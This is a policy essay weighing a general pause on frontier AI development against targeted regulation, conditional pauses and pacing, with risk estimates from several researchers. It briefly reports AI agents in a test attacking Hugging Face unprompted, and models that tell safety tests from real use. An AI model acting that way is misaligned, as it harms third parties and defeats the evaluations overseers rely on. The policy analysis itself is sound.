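# Whether a general pause on frontier AI development would be good policy, compared with targeted regulation

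## What is a general pause, and what are the alternatives?

A general pause on frontier AI development is a government-imposed halt on building more capable AI models, regardless of how any particular model performs in tests. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building better ones. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Since then, campaigners, legislators and company heads have used the words "pause", "moratorium" and "slowdown" for very different measures, ranging from stopping nearly everything to stopping nothing. It is therefore often hard to tell what a supporter or opponent of "a pause" has in mind.

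### What there is to stop

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a rule can apply to one stage and not the others. They first need compute, the computing power for training, studying and running models, which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding it for following instructions and finishing tasks.

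Then the company uses the model internally, often well before outsiders can, to write software, run experiments and help prepare its successor. Finally, the company releases the model, either by selling access through an app or online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

A law that requires approval before release leaves a company free to train a dangerous model and use it internally. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has recently placed limits on its own training and internal use. It delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and now plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

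People who want frontier development stopped fear several kinds of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), named loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people cannot stop them. This fear has grown because AI now helps build the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group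 with the same faults could take over "the entire internet".

### Four kinds of policy

Proposals can be compared by what they would stop, what would trigger the stop, how long it would last, what would end it, and who would enforce it.

A *general pause* is a government-enforced halt to all frontier AI development. It starts when the law takes effect and does not depend on findings about any particular model. It may last for a fixed term or until developers meet a stated requirement for restarting, called a *resumption condition*.

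*Targeted regulation* lets development continue. Legislators impose duties, such as testing, disclosure, security and incident reporting, to address specific risks or practices. These duties apply to whoever crosses some threshold, often an amount of training compute, and last until legislators change the law. A regulator or a public prosecutor enforces them, usually with fines.

Under a *conditional pause*, a developer continues work until a test or risk assessment produces a specified result. It must then stop until specified safeguards are in place. A government could enforce such a rule, but the best-known versions are responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary. In these policies, a developer lists the safeguards it must have before it builds or releases models with particular dangerous capabilities.

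*Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The limit needs no trigger and has no obvious end date, because it is meant to keep capabilities from outpacing safeguards for as long as that remains a risk. Companies might agree on the limit among themselves or governments might impose it, but either way someone has to check that companies comply.

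These policies overlap somewhat. A strict enough speed limit amounts to a pause, and a general pause with a resumption condition is much like a conditional pause, because both end when developers have the required safeguards. But they differ in their default. A general pause stops development until someone has shown that it is safe, whereas a conditional pause allows it until a test detects danger. This difference matters most when the tests are poor, because a general pause then holds back harmless models, while a conditional pause lets dangerous ones through.

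### Three calls for a halt

The 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter said that the pause did not cover AI development in general, and it called for research to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

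During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not make restarting conditional on finishing the protocols, and they did not specify how to measure a system's power. More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory agreed to the request.

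In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. The prohibition would have no end date and would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The 2023 letter was broader in scope and asked for a much shorter pause, with a set length but no condition for resuming. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 statement.

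On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In the announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), its sponsors described it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones, but companies could go on training new models in the data centres they already have. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

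The halt would last until Congress had passed laws meeting three requirements and had expressly ended the moratorium in one of those laws. First, federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before release, which is the only one of the three requirements that has much to do with catastrophe. Second, the laws would have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains and include policies to prevent job losses. Third, they would have to stop new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead against the wishes of local communities, among other requirements.

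The Secretary of Energy could enforce the bill by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fines. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. This is the only provision that addresses the objection that development would move abroad.

The bill's opening findings reflect a mixture of motives. They list ten warnings or plans from prominent figures. Six concern the replacement of human workers, and one, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, puts the probability of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version later, on 24 June, with nine cosponsors. The Senate announcement referred to products that threaten "the future of humanity", but her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI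 Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has "long-term economic and social stability" in the corresponding line. A change in a press release proves little, but it is the kind of drift that worries people who want a pause to prevent catastrophe.

The widest of the three calls came on 29 September 2026. More than sixty civil society organisations and experts backed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed it, gives the full statement in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories defined frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm, not by its rank among existing models. They called on governments to ban its development, financing and sale worldwide at once, and to begin negotiating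 a binding agreement. They also called on companies to stop deployment, which would mean withdrawing models already in use.

The signatories set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- independent certification of models before release, including effective containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental checks along the whole supply chain, with civil and criminal liability for executives;
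- a prohibition on systems whose capabilities nobody can reliably control, including uncontained recursive self-improvement;
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Certification and the ban on uncontrollable capabilities relate directly to catastrophe. Supply-chain checks are much less closely related to it, but development would still have to wait for them.

### The proposals side by side

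The table lists these three calls alongside an example of each alternative. The example of targeted regulation is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The conditional scheme is Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy of September 2023. The pacing scheme is the plan in Amodei's September 2026 essay. That essay followed a July statement in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Willison, 2026).

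| Proposal | What stops | Trigger | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | None; immediate start | At least six months | No stated condition | The laboratories themselves; governments as a fallback |
| U.S. Senate data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres; some hardware exports | Enactment of the bill | Open-ended | New federal laws on product approval, workers and data centres, with a clause ending the halt | US Departments of Energy and Commerce |
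| Civil society statement in Media Rights Agenda, September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI | None; immediate start | Open-ended | Five conditions on oversight, disclosure, liability, prohibited capabilities and critical sectors | Governments, later under a binding treaty |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Nothing; developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies | Permanent | Repeal or amendment | State attorney general, through civil penalties |
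| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, 2023 version | Anthropic's own training or release of more capable models | Capabilities that outrun the company's safeguards | As long as the gap lasts | The required safeguards in place | Anthropic |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities advance more slowly | None; a continuing limit | Open-ended; he hopes to gain a year or two | Risk prevention that keeps up with capabilities | Outside evaluators inside each company, then governments |

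Only the civil society statement proposes a general pause in the strict sense. The 2023 letter first asked for voluntary restraint, and the data-centre bill restricts the supply of compute but not training itself. An argument against one of the three may therefore not apply to the other two. For example, the objection that six months is too short to achieve anything does not apply to an open-ended moratorium, and the objection that a construction ban leaves existing data centres running does not apply to a ban on development.

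Under none of the three calls could a developer restart work simply by showing that a particular model is safe. The restart depends on the passing of time, on Congress, or on new institutions. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, adequate safeguards for the model in question were enough. Supporters can defend a general pause's stricter terms by arguing that nobody yet knows how to show that a model is safe. But the length of the pause then depends on how quickly politicians act, and they may have their own reasons to act slowly or to end it early.

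### Two separate questions

Writers on both sides often conflate two questions that can have different answers: whether a halt would reduce risk, and whether people should ask governments to mandate one.

Whether halting frontier development would reduce risk is a separate question from whether a voter, campaigner or researcher should demand a mandatory pause. The second question depends on the possible results of making that demand, compared with not making it. The demand could lead to the law its supporters want, no law, a law called a pause that leaves out the important parts, or a halt in one country while the work moves to another. It could also make milder rules easier or harder to pass. Someone who is sure that a verified worldwide halt would prevent disaster may therefore still oppose the demand, because they expect mostly bad results from it. Another person may doubt that a halt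 would achieve much but welcome the demand, hoping it makes moderate regulation look reasonable.

The week after Sanders introduced the Senate bill, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, because the version most likely to pass would set safety back. Leicht accepts the advocates' view of the risks only for the sake of argument, and thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. The argument does not depend on that optimism.

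People also confuse the two questions when they cite endorsements. In support of their bill, the sponsors cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. They also cited Amodei, who said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both men were talking about everyone slowing or stopping together, so their remarks don't show what they think of an American ban on data-centre construction, which would begin without any assurance that others would follow.

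The answer to the question about risk may also depend on when a pause happens. Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that this was no longer true by 2026.

In early December 2026, no government had enacted a general pause, but leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had publicly backed Amodei's September proposal, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation to limit the speed of development, but described a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The civil society signatories had taken the companies' admissions as grounds for halting development altogether.

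## How much would a halt reduce the risk?

People who disagree about a government pause often agree that halting frontier development would make a catastrophe less likely, but how much less likely matters. A large reduction in risk would justify considerable cost and political trouble. If the reduction were only slight, a badly drafted law could easily do more harm than good.

Most published estimates concern loss of control, and they depend on *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users intend. Forecasters have to judge how likely researchers are to align very powerful systems if development continues at full speed, and how much a few more years would improve their chances.

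### What people could do with the time

A halt leaves existing models exactly as dangerous as they were. It helps by holding capabilities still while researchers, companies and governments catch up.

The most direct gain from a halt is more safety research for each step in capability. Without a halt, there may be very little time for that research. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Eli Lifland gave a personal median estimate of two years from AI that fully automates coding to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development. If researchers have two years to understand a series of increasingly capable systems, an extra year would increase their time by half.

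Institutions could also improve during a halt. Companies need protection against the theft of their models, and internal rules that they will still follow when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. Governments need inspectors who understand the technology. This work can reduce risk even without a breakthrough in alignment research.

Finally, people would learn more about the danger itself. Researchers who had studied the same models for years could say with more confidence what had gone wrong and what a safe successor would require. Their findings might persuade governments that they should extend the halt or that they could end it.

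### Estimates from hardly anything to tenfold

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped to refine and promote responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a "durable, global, effectively enforced, and hardware-inclusive" pause would reduce risk further than even very good RSPs. He thought the effects on risk would be "more ambiguous" if only the West halted large training runs and chip production continued, partly because development would move to countries with laxer rules.

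In the same post, Christiano wrote that very good RSPs, implemented effectively, might cut the risk perhaps tenfold, a figure people still argue about. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before any catastrophe, at which point developers would either put adequate protections in place or stop. In the comments, he wrote that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", so the figure assumes more than voluntary promises by a few companies. It also allows for halts, since he thought that very good policies would stop development for a long time if alignment turned out to be extremely difficult.

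If very good responsible scaling policies would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, as Christiano estimated, an immediate halt could reduce it by at most one more percentage point. But this holds only if countries adopt and enforce such policies, and Christiano's main worry was that they might not.

Lifland replied that the tenfold claim "seems wild". He thought most of the uncertainty about how AI turns out comes from how hard alignment is, and that extra effort helps only within a limited range of difficulty. In his view, a halt of a few years prevents disaster only if alignment is too hard to solve without the extra time but not so hard that researchers would still fail with it, and he doubted many cases fall in that range. His forecast at the time was that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of AI catastrophe from about 60 percent to about 50 percent, a reduction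 by a factor of only 1.2. He also allowed for the difficulty of enforcing a treaty.

Christiano answered that the range was wider than Lifland supposed, and he put the gap between low and high effort at about a thousandfold. He argued that people would try far harder than usual once governments had stopped a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years over safety. Even if researchers still failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the world could hold off for many years, long enough for new technologies or institutions to change the situation.

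This changed Lifland's view somewhat. He had doubted that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove more than about 5 percent of the risk, but on reflection he thought 20 percent was reasonable. He also raised his estimate of how much very good RSPs could reduce the risk, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, still far below a factor of ten.

In March 2026 Lifland marked the treaty forecast as one he no longer agreed with. He gave no replacement figure and did not say whether the old one was too high or too low. His later work suggests that he now expects more from an agreement. He co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's own figures imply a larger effect than ten points. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives an illustrative fall in takeover risk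 from 75 percent to about 40 percent under American rules alone. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts the chance of total catastrophe under the international plan at about 15 percent.

Lifland does not think just any delay would be enough. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has an ending in which a company slows down for a few months and survives. He told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending for a world where two or three months is too short to solve alignment, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic because it needed so much cooperation between governments.

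The most detailed set of estimates comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and another co-author of *AI 2040*. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) compares five situations with decreasing political will. The table combines his descriptions with the risk figures as Charbel Raphael, a critic of the analysis, listed them.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | How much time | Risk of AI takeover |
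|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government | One to three years | 13% |
| C | A leading company, by using up its own lead | Two to nine months | 20% |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest | Hardly any | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

Going from Plan D to Plan A cuts the risk more than sixfold, which is much closer to Christiano's estimate than to Lifland's. But a company that seriously uses a lead of some months already removes 25 percentage points compared with Plan D, and the many additional years in Plan A remove only another 13. The people in charge also care less and spend less on safety further down the table, so the plans differ in more than time. None of the plans is a complete halt, and even Plan A includes a slow, controlled advance to very capable AI. Greenblatt concluded that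 people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D.

A person can believe that a short halt would achieve almost nothing and still want a very long one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours shutting down frontier development, thinks that even ten years of careful progress would probably fail. In remarks collected in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he expected humans working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thought Plan A's main value was the chance that it would frighten world leaders into a full shutdown.

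All these numbers are personal judgements, mostly from people who think an AI takeover is quite likely. They matter less to people who think the risk is lower. For someone who puts it at 2 percent, even a tenfold reduction lowers it by only 1.8 percentage points. Those who are worried disagree mainly about how long a halt would have to last, and few of them doubt that a long, verified, worldwide halt would help at least a little.

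### Does safety research need stronger models?

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, is one of those few. In 2023 Belrose took part in a debate on pausing AI. The participants all considered AI dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

Belrose argued that alignment research depends on trying methods on real systems, seeing how they fail, and correcting them. A halt would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could "already align pretty well", so they would have little left to learn. Useful alignment methods also tend to make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, made models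 better behaved and much more useful. A ban on capability research would therefore hold back alignment research as well.

As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They worked on theory and toy problems, and Belrose judged that most of the results had little bearing on the AI that companies later built. A halt might bring those conditions back and let plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy.

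Later research partly supports Belrose. Fattahi (2026), summarizing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, noted that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. A team working only with GPT-4 would have had much less opportunity to study this problem, or to study attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which took a large group of capable agents working together. Amodei makes a similar argument for his view that slowing down made little sense in 2023.

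Researchers can study other failures on far weaker systems. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Small models also need little computing power, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and look inside the model for the cause. A fix found in a small model may not work on a frontier model, but researchers could still test it on existing frontier models during a halt.

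Belrose's argument is therefore much stronger against a halt in 2023 than against one in late 2026. Today's models already recognise when they are being tested and work together in ways their developers did not intend, and researchers are far from learning all they can from them. These failures also count against the claim that alignment was going well. It may have been going well for GPT-4, but that success may not have carried over to later models.

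The objection would grow stronger again as a halt went on, because researchers would eventually run short of new things to learn from the same models. The AI Futures Project considers a slowdown most valuable late in AI development, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. Some of its members think slowing aggressively today would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit.

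### The overhang

A halt to training does not by itself stop factories from making better chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the halt ends, developers can use these accumulated improvements, called an *overhang*, all at once, and capabilities may jump. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because developers have less chance to find faults at each step and can't use a well-tested model to help check one that is only slightly stronger.

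Belrose quantified the hardware part of the overhang. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continued during a halt of *t* years, the same money would buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computing power at the end, or 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Over the six months that the 2023 letter requested, the increase would be only about 15 percent. The overhang is thus mainly an objection to long halts, which would also give safety researchers the most time.

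Besides getting cheaper chips, companies could keep building data centres during a halt and save the new hardware for when training resumes. The AI Futures Project expects that even if a government made them use all their compute to serve outside customers, they might generate and store training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The simplest remedy for a hardware overhang is to restrict hardware as well as training, which is why Christiano made it a condition. The Senate's data-centre bill restricts compute but not training. It would produce a much smaller overhang than a ban on training, but it wouldn't stop better methods from raising capabilities.

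Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability with less compute, is harder to restrict. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic warned that researchers still free to publish would probably find a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, in which case limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress too. A third estimated that heavy restrictions on compute could in many cases provide 15 to 30 more years, even as methods kept improving. These are guesses that nobody has been able to test by cutting off compute.

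Governments could also end a halt gradually by raising the permitted size of models in steps. Belrose doubted that they would manage it, because countries outside the agreement would be catching up and the pressure to lift the limits quickly would grow. Even a gradual exit would have to let capabilities rise faster than they would have without the halt, or hardware would keep accumulating.

Some supporters of an international agreement accept that unused compute could fuel a very fast advance if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this compute "dry tinder". *AI 2040* therefore proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to deprive both sides of that hardware if the deal breaks down. This would remove the reward for leaving the agreement, but it would require rival powers to accept a standing threat to some of their most valuable property.

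An overhang means that a ten-year halt delays dangerous AI by less than ten years, because developers make up some of the lost ground afterwards. The halt could still help if people used the time to learn how to align much stronger systems. They would then be better prepared for the jump in capabilities when it ended than they would have been for slower progress without that knowledge. If they learned little, they would be worse off than without a halt. How much risk a long halt removes therefore depends heavily on how it ends, which governments cannot settle in advance.

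### The cost of waiting

Delay has a downside even for those who think the danger is great. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, described a strong presumption that scientific and technological progress is good, but treated AI as a big exception. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer. If so, each year of delay would mean the deaths of some people whom AI could have saved.

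Some of AI's benefits would still arrive during a halt to development, because a halt does not have to stop anyone from using existing models, and businesses and hospitals have not yet made full use of them. Zvi notes that the American economy grows explosively during the slowdown in *AI 2040*, although he finds the scenario's economic projections too optimistic. The civil society moratorium of September 2026 would give up more of these benefits, since it asks companies to withdraw models already in use.

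In 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom modelled the best time to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. He found that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake, because they will all die eventually without some great medical advance. Under many assumptions, the best course in his models is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

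A simple calculation shows what drives this kind of result. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end death from ageing and disease at once, which is extremely generous to AI, and that a catastrophe would kill everybody. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year; call that share *m*. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe without delay and *r* the amount by which a year's delay lowers it. Waiting a year then saves more of the people alive today if

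(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *r*) > 1 − *p*,

which is roughly the same as *r* > *m*(1 − *p*). If the risk is 60 percent, the year has to lower it by only about 0.3 percentage points. On the same assumptions, the ten-point reduction in Lifland's withdrawn forecast would justify more than twenty years of delay.

The calculation leaves out the ordinary years people would enjoy during a delay, and it gives no weight to future generations. Including either would strengthen the case for delay, since extinction would deprive all later generations of their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits they receive. Poverty and illness during the delay weaken the case.

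The result of this calculation depends on how fast the risk falls with each year of waiting. A high risk is a poor reason to wait if waiting does not lower it. A halt might easily be justified in its early years, when researchers had a large backlog of problems to study, but not later, once they had learned most of what they could from existing models. The case for resuming development would then be strong even if the risk was still high.

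## Why might a mandated pause be poor policy even if a halt would help?

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with Christiano that a sufficiently good pause would solve the problem, but he declined to campaign for one. He thought that requiring experts to endorse whatever would work in theory hurts their cause. As an example, he said that making climate scientists call for the end of capitalism would not help the climate.

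A reader of that discussion pointed out that some people don't call for a pause because they think it would be excellent but will never happen, while others think governments would carry it out badly and leave the world in more danger. Campaigners such as PauseAI object to the first reason because they want everyone who favours a halt to say so, whatever the odds. They object much less to people who sincerely expect a harmful law.

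The argument that a mandated pause would be poor policy runs roughly as follows. The word "pause" leaves open what would stop and when it could restart. The politicians who fill in those details will care more about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies than about catastrophe, so they will drop the parts that matter most for safety. The resulting pause will be worse than no pause, or at least worse than targeted rules would have been. Different people have argued for each step, and someone can accept one while rejecting the next.

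### A demand without an end point

In 2023, Hubinger complained that calls for a pause were vague. He had helped draft Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, so he was partly defending his own work. He welcomed pause campaigns because he thought they pushed in the right direction and built public support. But a legislator persuaded by a campaign still doesn't know what a company must do before it can resume development. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition for resuming in mind, so they should ask for that condition directly, as part of a rule that stops development when tests find danger.

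People who have no such condition want a permanent stop. Hubinger sympathised with them but thought the demand unrealistic. An immediate stop would require companies and governments to give up money they are making now, whereas a rule tied to dangerous capabilities would cost them only profits they might make later. A stop would also apply to every large model, including those with no evidence against them, which makes it hard to persuade people who doubt the danger. Campaigners also can't win a stop in stages, whereas a company can adopt a testing rule this year and a government can tighten it the next.

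Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, liked conditional rules for a related reason. Some people think the danger is far off, some expect safety research to keep up, and some care mainly about staying ahead of rival countries. All of them could agree that certain test results would justify stopping, though few would agree to stop today.

One reader objected to Hubinger by defending the 2023 open letter, which specified an action, a threshold and a minimum length. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause would last, and when, if ever, it would end. The reader conceded that the criteria for ending it might look a lot like a responsible scaling policy, but wanted development to stop until such policies had wide international acceptance. Another reader said the letter's pause would continue until somebody had demonstrated that the risk was gone, though the letter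 contains no such clause. This disagreement among the letter's own defenders suggests that Hubinger was right to ask how the pause would end.

A better reply is that nobody yet knows how to write some safety conditions as a test. One reader proposed resuming development when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build very powerful AI without a large risk of extinction. That condition is sensible, but no one can turn it into a benchmark. Another reader worried that insisting on precise criteria too early would push researchers towards whatever they can measure and away from the problems most likely to kill people.

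Hubinger's own plan has the same gap, because a company could not write down when it would be safe to continue with the most dangerous models. It could write down when to stop, since researchers in 2023 could already run useful tests of what a model could do if it tried. Deciding when to continue would require tests of what the model would actually try to do, and Hubinger did not expect good ones for some time. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to check whether developers understood a model well enough to notice anything wrong with it, and he admitted that his plan failed if they never managed this. He answered critics that every story of success has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

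That is fair, but it applies to pause campaigners too. Neither side can state the final condition, and their real disagreement is over whether development should continue in the meantime.

Whether a mandated pause is good policy depends on how dangerous the next model is likely to be. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation carried a substantial risk of extinction. His critic had the same hunch, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. Several generations of models have since appeared without a catastrophe, so the hunch held up. It is a less reliable guide to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and have already produced one large attack that nobody ordered.

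The complaint about vagueness has also weakened because later proposals are more specific. The Senate bill has three requirements for ending its moratorium, and the civil society statement of September 2026 has five. The AI Futures Project includes a temporary mandated pause among its options for slowing American companies, and considers it relatively simple to enforce. For example, the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government puts in place other measures that would allow training to resume.

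In that version, development could resume once a set of rules existed. Legislators can write such a condition, and anyone can check whether it has been met. The rules might not make the next model safe, but a company would know what it was waiting for.

### How far Hubinger has changed his mind

Hubinger sounded much more alarmed about AI in 2026 than his case against vague pauses might suggest. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted him, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

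He also now supports forcing companies to slow down. In 2026 he proposed making them devote a minimum share of their compute to outside safety organisations, or to safety research that they publish in full, which would leave less for building stronger models. In 2023 he had wanted governments to adopt rules that would halt development only after certain test results. The new proposal would slow companies down whatever the test results, so his view is now much closer to that of the campaigners he criticised.

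His standard for judging proposals has hardly changed, though. He preferred this one to other ideas for a slowdown because it was concrete and outsiders could verify and enforce it. Companies know how they use their compute, and so do many of their employees, who could report cheating.

One reader asked Hubinger what was wrong with simply stopping research. Others answered that a stop would be far harder to pass in the United States, and that companies would still have to do safety work at some point. The reader replied that being much easier to pass is little advantage if a policy is also much less useful. Hubinger's 2023 objections are good reasons to draft a pause carefully, but they don't settle this disagreement or show whether legislators would pass a carefully drafted pause.

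### Who would write the law

Leicht argues that a pause could pass the U.S. Congress only with the support of people who dislike AI for many reasons, including lost jobs, concentrated wealth, environmental damage and the risk of extinction. Much of this coalition has already worked together against federal attempts to override state AI laws. But a coalition can block a bill just because everyone in it dislikes the bill, while writing one would force it to choose among its aims. That would put catastrophic risk at a disadvantage, because nearly all the other causes have bigger lobbies and more voters.

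Safety advocates would therefore lose the arguments over details. They might get a pause without the export ban, or obstacles to releasing models but no limits on what companies do with them internally. Timing would make this worse, because the politicians involved want an achievement before the next presidential primaries, and Leicht expects they could agree on a domestic moratorium long before anyone negotiated a treaty. Politicians would pass the moratorium, campaign on it, and promise to deal with the hard parts later.

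The best evidence on this so far is the Senate's data-centre bill, and it is mixed. A reader commenting on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a direct reply to the essay, noted that the bill includes an export ban, one of the provisions that were expected to be dropped. But to be exempt, a country would need laws that protect workers and the environment as well as laws against existential risks. The bill therefore ties its safety provision to the coalition's other aims, and a country with excellent AI safety laws but weak labour laws could not buy the chips.

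The prediction about internal use has held up better, since the bill does not limit training in existing data centres. Even so, a bill as introduced is a poor test of Leicht's prediction that legislators would bargain away the safety provisions to win votes. No pause bill has reached that stage.

The coalition's other motives can also help. People who object to data centres because of electricity bills want to restrict compute, as Christiano and Greenblatt do for safety reasons. If neighbours block a data centre, no company can train a model there, whatever the neighbours' reasons. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes a route to slower AI in which public anger about many harms produces a broad coalition, the coalition wins regulations that slow the companies down, and governments find it increasingly politically damaging to be seen supporting the industry. This can work only if governments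 do not come to see AI as a race for survival against their rivals.

Mixed motives are a bigger problem when it is time to end a pause. A coalition that mostly fears unemployment might lift the halt in return for a generous jobs programme, even if there had been no progress on alignment. It might also keep the halt going long after researchers had solved alignment. The Senate bill risks the second outcome because two of its three requirements for resuming development have little to do with catastrophe.

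Cost is another reason to expect a weakened law. A halt that includes hardware does more for safety but hurts some of the world's most valuable companies. In a discussion of Karnofsky's views, one reader estimated that stopping hardware for more than ten years would in effect dismantle Nvidia and badly damage TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and doubted that the public would accept the job losses. Another reader thought the damage would depend on how the policy was designed. If governments required chips that report how their owners use them, the existing manufacturers might develop that technology and keep their lead. But a long freeze on chipmaking would still be an obvious provision for legislators to cut, even in a coalition that is happy to block data centres.

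Leicht also thinks a pause probably won't pass. Ideas that appeal to populists on both the left and the right, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have tended to fail because moderates can block them. If a pause doesn't pass, most of the damage from pause campaigns would have to come from their effect on milder proposals, since a pause that is never enacted cannot send research abroad. The warning about a badly written pause matters mainly if the politics change suddenly.

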